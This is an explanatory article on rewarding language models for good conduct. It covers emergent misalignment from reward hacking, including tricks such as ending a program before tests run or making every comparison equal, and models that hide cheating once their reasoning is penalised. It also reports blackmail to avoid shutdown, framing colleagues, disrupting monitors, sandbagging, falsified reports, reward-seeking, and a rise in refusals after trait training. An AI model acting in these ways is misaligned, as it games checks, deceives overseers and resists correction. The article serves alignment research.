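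The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The baseline model received OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning tasks. For the trait-trained model, the trait conversations replaced 5 per cent of those tasks. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also used 53 tests of honesty, cheating, safety and health advice that other people had designed independently of the trait conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three tests.

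Good conduct also spread between domains. A model that received trait rewards only in health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still gave better health advice.

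The trait-trained model differed from the baseline in both its training conversations and its rewards. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. This is strong evidence that the choice of what to reward mattered and that training on difficult conversations was not enough.

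Some of the improvement came with extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 per cent. But when the researchers considered only requests that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, and on these the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11 points on the rest. The difference may have another explanation, such as the real-user tests leaving less room for improvement, but it still suggests that the overall average overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The study's error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so a second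 run might give noticeably different results.

### Resistance to harmful instructions and training

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to undo the good conduct by instructing both models to act as a bad medical adviser that gives inaccurate or misleading guidance. Across five health and mental health tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had become harder to steer towards harm but not harder to steer in general.

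They also trained models to give bad medical advice, to see whether the damage would spread to other conduct. The scores fell as follows:

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| General health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health advice | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules of conduct | 0.27 | 0.16 |

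The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but its other behaviour worsened much less. The comparison model, however, had received no reinforcement learning. Any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, regardless of what it rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't rule that out.

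### Rewarding a moral theory

OpenAI's criteria described good answers to particular conversations. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, instead rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for following a moral theory. They used utilitarianism (producing the most good), deontology (meeting obligations and respecting prohibitions) and virtue ethics (acting as a person of good character would).

Each dilemma offered two actions. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every dilemma under each theory and picked an action. It chose to kill the enemy under utilitarianism and to spare him under the other two. An and Du treated these choices as the correct answers, so the model they trained learned Claude's interpretation of each theory.

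An answer scored 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning associated with the theory, up to 2 points. The wrong choice could therefore score at most 1 point (−1 + 2), less than the 3 points for the right choice with no such words.

An and Du trained a separate copy of the model for each theory on 119 dilemmas. They tested it on 50 others, using instructions that didn't mention any theory:

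| Theory rewarded | Score before training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4 per cent of the time. An and Du first calculated s, a measure of how often the model's choices agreed with a theory, and then compared the three theories:

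score = e^(s/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(s/τ) for all three theories

The number τ determines how much the formula magnifies differences. For example, if the value were 0.9 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for each of the other two, and τ were 0.2, the utilitarian score would be 90.0 ÷ (90.0 + 4.5 + 4.5) ≈ 0.91. The scores show that the model's preferences shifted strongly, but they exaggerate how consistent it became.

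An and Du think the virtue training failed because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. This can't be the whole explanation, since the starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement and training lowered it. A person's character may also be harder to reduce to a choice between two actions and a list of words. The results for the other theories are somewhat inflated, because An and Du reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

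The experiment shows that reward can change how a model answers moral questions it wasn't trained on. The same method worked for two theories that often conflict, so its success isn't evidence that either is correct. The experiment also doesn't show that the model reasons as a utilitarian would, because the reward for reasoning only counted words.

### How cheating can spread

Developers also reward conduct they didn't intend. If passing a set of tests earns reward, a model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing a working program. Earning reward through such a shortcut is called reward hacking.

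Learning one kind of misconduct can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate insecure code, and the models began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward could have a similar effect. They taught their models some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by describing them in the instructions or by first training the models on documents about them. One trick ends the program before the tests run but reports success. Another makes every comparison come out as equal, so that any answer passes. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks from Anthropic's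 real training, where these tricks worked. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount that the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage work on AI safety.

A possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training selects among them. In that writing, people who cheat at one thing often lie about others, so rewarding a model for one kind of cheating could also strengthen a dishonest character. The same explanation fits OpenAI's results, where rewarding honesty about health may have strengthened a character that is also honest about code.

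### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers couldn't repeat MacDiarmid's experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried a version with public models in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The training tasks were programming problems so hard that a much stronger model solved only about 5 per cent of them, which made cheating the easiest way to earn reward.

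When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. The researchers also trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents about the tricks and then gave them no hints. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this case, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models then misbehaved at these rates:

| Training run | Overall misbehaviour | Framing a colleague |
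|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from a single test, in which a model could frame a colleague. As a control, Golechha and colleagues gave models the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than after the control training. The effect was less certain for Olmo 7B, because the control model also became slightly more prone to misbehave.

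Another group found no general misalignment. They trained two models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on a wide variety of coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models discovered ways to cheat on their own and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But training caused no noticeable increase in misbehaviour on the tests from MacDiarmid's experiment, which cover conduct such as sabotage and helping malicious users.

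### Why the results differ

Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B to imitate insecure code, as Betley had done with other models, and its overall misbehaviour rose by only about 4 percentage points. Olmo may be less prone to this kind of spread. But that can't fully explain the result for GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, because both became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them to imitate bad examples.

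Golechha and colleagues suggest that models with a weaker sense of who they are may not generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Nobody has tested this properly. If it's right, giving a model a detailed and consistent character, as Anthropic does with Claude, carries a risk, because that consistency would let bad conduct spread as well as good.

The documents about cheating may also contribute to general misalignment. In the British experiment, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved more after training on the documents, before they received any reward. The group that found no general misalignment used no such documents. But the documents can't be essential, since both MacDiarmid and the British team found that some misalignment still spread when they described the tricks in the instructions instead.

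The effect of using a greater variety of tricks is harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues used only three, few enough for a model to memorise, and they expected more variety to teach a more general tendency to cheat and so cause more misalignment. The group with more varied tasks found less misalignment, and suspects that its models learned separate techniques with little effect on their character. Because the two experiments also differed in many other ways, we can't tell from them whether variety increases misalignment.

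The experiments also measured misbehaviour differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Golechha and colleagues found that MacDiarmid's tests often counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned, so they dropped two of the tests and graded the rest more strictly. A model may also hide its misbehaviour. A cheating Olmo model misbehaved less when the researchers told it that they were evaluating it than when they told it to act ethically, although the samples were small.

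Reward hacking can make a model misbehave more generally, but it doesn't always, and no one can yet predict when it will.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved less in other situations. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Nevan Wichers and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that models told to misbehave in training were less likely to misbehave later without being told to.

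The explanation may be that permission changes what cheating reveals about the model. A model that cheats against instructions is acting like a disobedient or dishonest assistant, and reward strengthens that character. If it has permission to cheat, it is acting like an obedient assistant playing an odd game, so rewarding it may not make it disobedient or dishonest.

The British team could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions about cheating. It learned to cheat in every case, fastest when the instructions encouraged it and slowest when they forbade it. But the model framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what one would expect from MacDiarmid's results. The researchers had used a training setting that later turned out to weaken emergent misalignment, so this may have been a poor test.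 The group that found no general misalignment tried the reverse instruction, telling its models that cheating would be terrible and evil. The models soon resumed cheating and still didn't become misaligned in other ways.

Inoculation prompting also leaves a model that has learned how to cheat, so preventing the cheating would be better where possible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating, using Qwen3-4B. In one task the model could overwrite the tests for its code, and in another it earned part of its reward by flattering a medical patient. The best methods produced a model that performed about as well as one trained where cheating was impossible, without a significant increase in cheating. However, the results varied between training runs, and penalties work only when a monitor detects the cheating.

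### Penalising what a model admits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and admitting a shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 0.5. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, an admitted shortcut 0.5 and an unadmitted one 1. The penalty therefore gives the model a reason to hide its cheating but not to stop.

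Google found evidence of this in a small training run, not part of any released model, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

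If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the beginning would have become 126 by the end. Unadmitted shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while admitted ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought it was becoming much more honest.

In a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would usually be. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

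A model can also stop admitting shortcuts even when nobody penalises it for admitting them. Golechha and colleagues found that strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model led Olmo models to write as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheat. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause.

### Training on good reasons

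Rewarding an answer makes a model more likely to give it again, but doesn't show the model what was good about it. Developers can also train a model on text that explains why some conduct is better. The main experiments on this approach used imitation and text prediction, not reward, so they don't directly show whether explanation works better than reward.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from Anthropic's finding that, in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

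The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios and trained the model to imitate answers in which an AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent, although the scenarios closely resembled the tests. They then produced new answers by asking the AI to think carefully about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, and removed that request before training. The AI did the right thing in these answers too, but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

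The difference suggests that reasons help, but the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, because the researchers had asked for openness and deference to human decisions as well as explanations. The results also don't show that the model had adopted the reasons, since it learned to write explanations that users would see.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Claude has nothing of its own at stake in them and takes no action. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour by the same amount as training on about 28 times as much text about an AI facing temptation. It also improved the model's conduct on a broader set of tests, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the scenarios.

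The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The trained model misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time with this revision and 19 per cent without it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models to predict the text of documents about the constitution and of stories about admirable AIs. A large collection of these reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted when they later gave a smaller model reinforcement learning to discourage harmful conduct, so explanation and reward can work together. The researchers also say that training on the same scenarios with suitable rewards had similar effects to imitation, so their results shouldn't be read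 as evidence against training by reward. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from cheating if its training tasks reward cheating.

### The same conduct for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations change what a model learns from later examples. They first trained models to predict documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, and then to imitate conversations that reflected those values. In tests where a company's AI agent learned that it might be replaced, this training reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples that included reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

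The advantage may not last when examples are plentiful. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

Li and colleagues also compared documents that stated five rules with documents that added either explanations or more detailed rules. Both additions improved the models' conduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

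A simpler experiment shows why the reasons behind conduct can matter even when they don't change the conduct in training. Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents said the preferences came from valuing affordable things, and the other's said they came from valuing American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations fit either value, and the documents determined which one each copy learned. Rewards for good conduct can be ambiguous in the same way, because a grader who sees only the conduct can't tell which value led to it.

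## Would an AI rewarded for good conduct come to value it?

A model rewarded for good conduct may come to value the conduct or to seek the reward, and it can behave identically in training either way.

### Two honest models

Suppose two language models each answer 100 questions, and a grader gives a point for every honest answer. One model is honest because it values honesty, the other because it expects the grader to check. Both score 100, and they behave differently only when nobody is checking and a lie would be useful.

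Now suppose that on 5 of the 100 questions the grader wrongly prefers a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". The model that values honesty scores 95. The other model can score 100 if it predicts these mistakes. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, if an honest answer scores 0 and a false one scores 1, the false answer is above their average of 0.5. Training then makes the false answer more likely and the honest one less likely, which can strengthen the wrong motive.

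More varied training often fixes a model that has learned the wrong goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a game-playing program that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Developers could correct this by moving the coin around. But Højmark and colleagues point out that variety may not help against reward-seeking. A grader marks every question about honesty, however varied the questions are, so a model that correctly anticipates the grader will do well on all of them.

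Psychologists faced the same difficulty in testing psychological egoism, since selfish and altruistic helpers may act the same way. Daniel Batson made progress by changing what participants could gain by not helping. Researchers can try something similar with a model by changing what it expects the grader to reward.

### Does reward become the goal?

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes how a system makes decisions without necessarily becoming what the system wants. A high score only changes a language model's weights so that whatever produced the answer has more influence next time.

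*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example originally from Turner. An AI might contain a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish it sees. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the pattern. The pattern responds to rubbish and doesn't have to represent reward.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, also in 2022. They proposed that a person's values consist of many learned patterns, or shards, each active in certain situations. A baby who gets reward from the taste of juice first learns to reach for juice that is in view. As the child learns to plan, the same tendency leads them to plan ways of getting juice. The child ends up wanting juice, not the brain signal that juice causes. Most adults likewise don't want to take heroin, although they know it would be intensely rewarding. If people can learn to care about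 their friends in this way, an AI rewarded for honesty might learn to care about honesty.

The human example shows that reward can shape what people want without becoming the thing they want, as Garson also argued. But some people do chase a drug's high, and others help mainly to win approval. The example also doesn't show how often reward will shape an AI's motives without becoming its goal. Critics replied to Turner that reinforcement is only one of the processes that form human minds, so people are weak evidence about systems that developers train much more heavily by reward. Unlike a baby, a language model has read about graders and training, so the idea of doing whatever the grader rewards is available to it from the start.

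### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They tested four versions saved at different points in a long course of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes an example from one late version. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the input mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

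Such examples are poor measurements, because a model may suspect that a note like this is a test. The researchers instead trained copies of each version to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks about what the grader rewards. If this training changed a copy's behaviour, then its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as if a claim were true.

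Instilling a single belief isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code, and starts using them, may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. They then calculated:

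grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The average gap across 14 coding tests and three features of style grew between the early and late versions of o3, whichever party opposed the grader. It changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

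Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The two versions broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
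| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the early version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and not honesty, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled ((0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2.1). In the late version, the same belief raised the odds almost 70-fold ((0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68). The results were similar when the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it dishonest. The opposite belief made a copy of it honest, even though that copy had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only that copy would have found it honest, with no way of knowing that its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

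To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Learning to cheat raised the average grader gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120B and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

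The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Above all, the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers reward good conduct.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, offer some evidence on that question. They compared the late version of o3 with the released model, which had received safety training. They measured how often each reasoned about grading or oversight that lay outside the scenario it was in, and how often it misbehaved:

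| Test | Reasoning about oversight: late version → released model | Misbehaviour: late version → released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On a third test, an impossible programming task, reasoning about oversight fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The improvement in the log test could mean that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or only that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. A model can also think about its grader without trying to please it, so these figures are weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the experiments that changed the model's beliefs.

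### When reward-seeking spreads

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reinforcement learning can be expected to favour reward-seeking. It divides an AI's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on ordinary skill at the task.

An example with invented numbers shows the basic effect. Suppose 10 of 100 answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 90 per cent of these succeed, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Then 9 of the 63 successful answers, or 14 per cent, involve reasoning about the grader. If each new batch resembled the successful answers in the last one, and the success rates stayed the same, the share would reach 46 per cent after five rounds and 86 per cent after ten. If both kinds of answer succeeded equally often, the share would stay at 10 per cent.

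Success rates change as the model gets better at the task. The model mostly practises ordinary skills at first, so on a single kind of task these may become as effective as reward-seeking before reward-seeking spreads. With many kinds of task, the model may have to learn each skill separately, while the ability to work out what a grader rewards is useful on all of them. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

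Habits other than reward-seeking also carry over between tasks. A reader of the essay gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honesty may be another, since OpenAI's model became more honest about code after training that rewarded good conduct only in health conversations. Varied training could spread both honesty and reward-seeking, and which spreads faster would depend on how often graders reward clever falsehoods.

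Researchers have begun to replace such reasoning with measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the method in several training set-ups, and the results support their account of how traits spread. Whether reward-seeking takes over in a particular model still depends on how much it helps in that model.

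*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In simplified form:

change in a trait's average = its covariance with reward ÷ average reward + changes in the trait itself

The researchers trained a model on school mathematics and followed 15 features of its internal activity over 20 updates. They kept the early layers of the network fixed, so the equation's last term was zero and only selection could change the features' averages. The equation predicted these changes accurately. Because covariance measures only whether a trait goes together with reward, a motive can spread by accompanying good answers even if it doesn't cause them. This applies to a concern for honesty as much as to a desire to please the grader.

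A model that doesn't seek reward may still not value good conduct. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Steve Byrnes imagines an AI that earns reward when its user's heart rate, sleep and step count improve. It might seize control of the reward signal, which would be reward-seeking. It might instead come to value the measurements themselves and force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. Even if Turner is right that reward rarely becomes the goal, developers would still have to worry about which goal the model learns instead.

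### How AI training differs from a human life

The human case is encouraging only to the extent that AI resembles people, and an important difference is where reward comes from. A person's reward function is part of the brain and, if Byrnes is right, responds to thoughts, so someone can feel ashamed of planning a lie that nobody would discover. An outside grader usually judges only what a model writes or does. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following them but to take no pride in doing so. The difference in where reward comes from is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI rewarded for good conduct would come to value it. Letting the grader read the model's reasoning isn't a simple remedy, as Google's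 accidental penalty showed.

People also learn throughout their lives, whereas developers usually train a language model and then leave its weights unchanged while people use it. After training, a good motive therefore can't fade for lack of reward, but experience can't correct a bad one. A reward-seeking model that detects that training has ended may have no further reason to behave well. Developers can retrain a model when they catch it misbehaving, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this may favour models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

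According to the inborn reward account, other people's distress troubles children before anyone trains them. Reinforcement learning gives a language model no such response unless the developers build one in. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents almost never shared food when their reward did not depend on their partner's needs. For an AI that learned only from reward, this would count heavily against the optimistic view. But such an AI would also lack hunger, jealousy and the desire for revenge, so any good motive it acquired would compete with fewer others.

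People have vulnerable bodies and live among others of similar power, who can catch them lying and refuse to help them later. Honesty therefore often benefits them, and even someone who starts out honest for selfish reasons has years to become attached to it. An AI much more capable than the people checking it would risk less by being caught. This difference is a reason to doubt that an AI rewarded for good conduct would come to value it, and it matters more as AI becomes more capable.

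### Approval and human intuitions

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked or admired, makes human intuitions about AI misleading. Nearly everyone has it, so people mistake its effects for features of intelligence.

Byrnes thinks that someone saving for a car usually enjoys the saving itself, rather than enduring it for a benefit in three months, because they feel proud of the plan and imagine friends admiring it. People also accept that their values will change, as long as those they admire would approve. An AI that simply wanted to cure cancer would have a reason to prevent such changes, since it would be less likely to find a cure if it stopped wanting one. When people learn that someone dislikes their help, they usually try to help in another way, whereas an AI without Approval Reward might treat the objection as an obstacle.

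If Byrnes is right, optimists and pessimists about AI often disagree because they imagine different kinds of mind. Optimists think of people and of language models that imitate them, while pessimists think of agents that pursue a fixed goal as effectively as possible, in which Approval Reward has no natural place. Byrnes expects future AI to learn mainly by reinforcement, as the brain does, and to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

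The argument relies on a theory of the brain that is still speculative. Pride might explain why people save for cars, but so might the ability to imagine owning one. The general warning doesn't depend on these details, however, because people with psychopathy can be intelligent and know the rules without caring much about them. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI to care just because it is intelligent. A supporter of the teaching and reasoning account could agree but argue that an AI might still learn to care from good teaching, without an inborn desire for approval.

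### Risks of copying social rewards

Byrnes hopes programmers could write something like human social rewards into an AI that learns as the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes would leave out the desire to pick fights and the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. Copying only sympathy and the desire for approval would still be risky.

The AI might sympathise with the wrong things. Human sympathy seems to start from cues such as faces and voices. People usually sympathise with family members and not with bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI might care as little about people as people care about bacteria if its cues were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too broad. Software can already detect human speech, which could serve as one cue. Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people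 and to treat animals well only as far as people want, so it would adopt people's indifference to animals as well as their kindness. People also stop seeing someone as a person when sympathy becomes uncomfortable, and an AI that learned in a similar way might do the same.

Good conduct might also depend on the possibility of being caught. When tempted to lie, Byrnes imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A very powerful AI could make plans so secure that this thought would never arise. If it wanted admiration, it might alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

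Byrnes also gives a more hopeful interpretation. Byrnes worries about being found out in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, but feels little discomfort about openly annoying someone by disagreeing. Byrnes's motive therefore seems to be pride in being honest rather than fear of disapproval. People can also care about how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, which gives them no reason to manipulate a real audience. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

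Training an AI to seek approval from particular people may be the wrong way to make it value good conduct. An AI that wants one person's approval can sometimes win it without being honest. Seeming honest also affects that person's reaction immediately, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He prefers to build on something the learner already enjoys. Someone who loves wine, for example, tends to admire other wine lovers and then to take pride in being one. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might similarly come to take pride in explaining things truthfully. Byrnes bases this partly on introspection and admits that the plan looks convoluted.

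If an AI had sympathy but no desire for approval, its reward would depend only on how people felt, and it might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. A desire for approval should discourage this, because most people would hate the idea, but the AI might slowly change social norms until people accepted it. Byrnes replies that overwhelming sympathy would lead to this kind of forced bliss and negligible sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the AI without dominating it. But the AI might not behave well at any such strength, and the right strength might change as the AI became more powerful.

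### Motives inherited from human writing

Language models differ both from babies and from the AI that Byrnes imagines, because they start by learning to predict human writing. Much of that writing is by or about people who value honesty. On the optimistic view, a model trained on it already has something like human motives, and reward only has to select the good ones.

This is a better argument for optimism than the comparison with raising a child, because it doesn't require reward to create concern for others from nothing. It also suggests that when two motives earn the same reward, each stays as common as it was. In the example with invented numbers, a motive behind 10 per cent of answers stayed at 10 per cent if it brought no advantage. Honest motives should therefore stay common if they are common at the start and graders rarely make mistakes. *toy models of initialisation effects on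 rl dynamics* describes related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what a model learned in earlier training.

But people also write about flattery, cheating and studying only for the exam, so a model could inherit reward-seeking from human writing too. Byrnes agrees that language models show some of the effects of Approval Reward because they imitate people. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to develop into human-level general intelligence, and so takes no side.

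The o3 experiments give the pessimists some support. The early version had learned from the same human writing as the late one, but its honesty depended much less on what it thought the grader rewarded. Motives learned from human writing can evidently lose influence during prolonged reinforcement learning. But while the late version behaved as if it cared too much about its grade, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that it had taken on a villainous character like those seen in emergent misalignment.

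Optimists can answer that these versions of o3 had received no reward for good conduct. OpenAI's trait-trained model had received such rewards, and it resisted instructions to give harmful advice. We would expect this if it valued good conduct, but also if it had learned that graders usually reward good conduct. Højmark's method could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of the trait-trained model that its grader rewards honesty and another that its grader rewards successful lies. If both copies stayed honest, that would be much better evidence that the model values honesty than a high score on any test it expects someone to grade.
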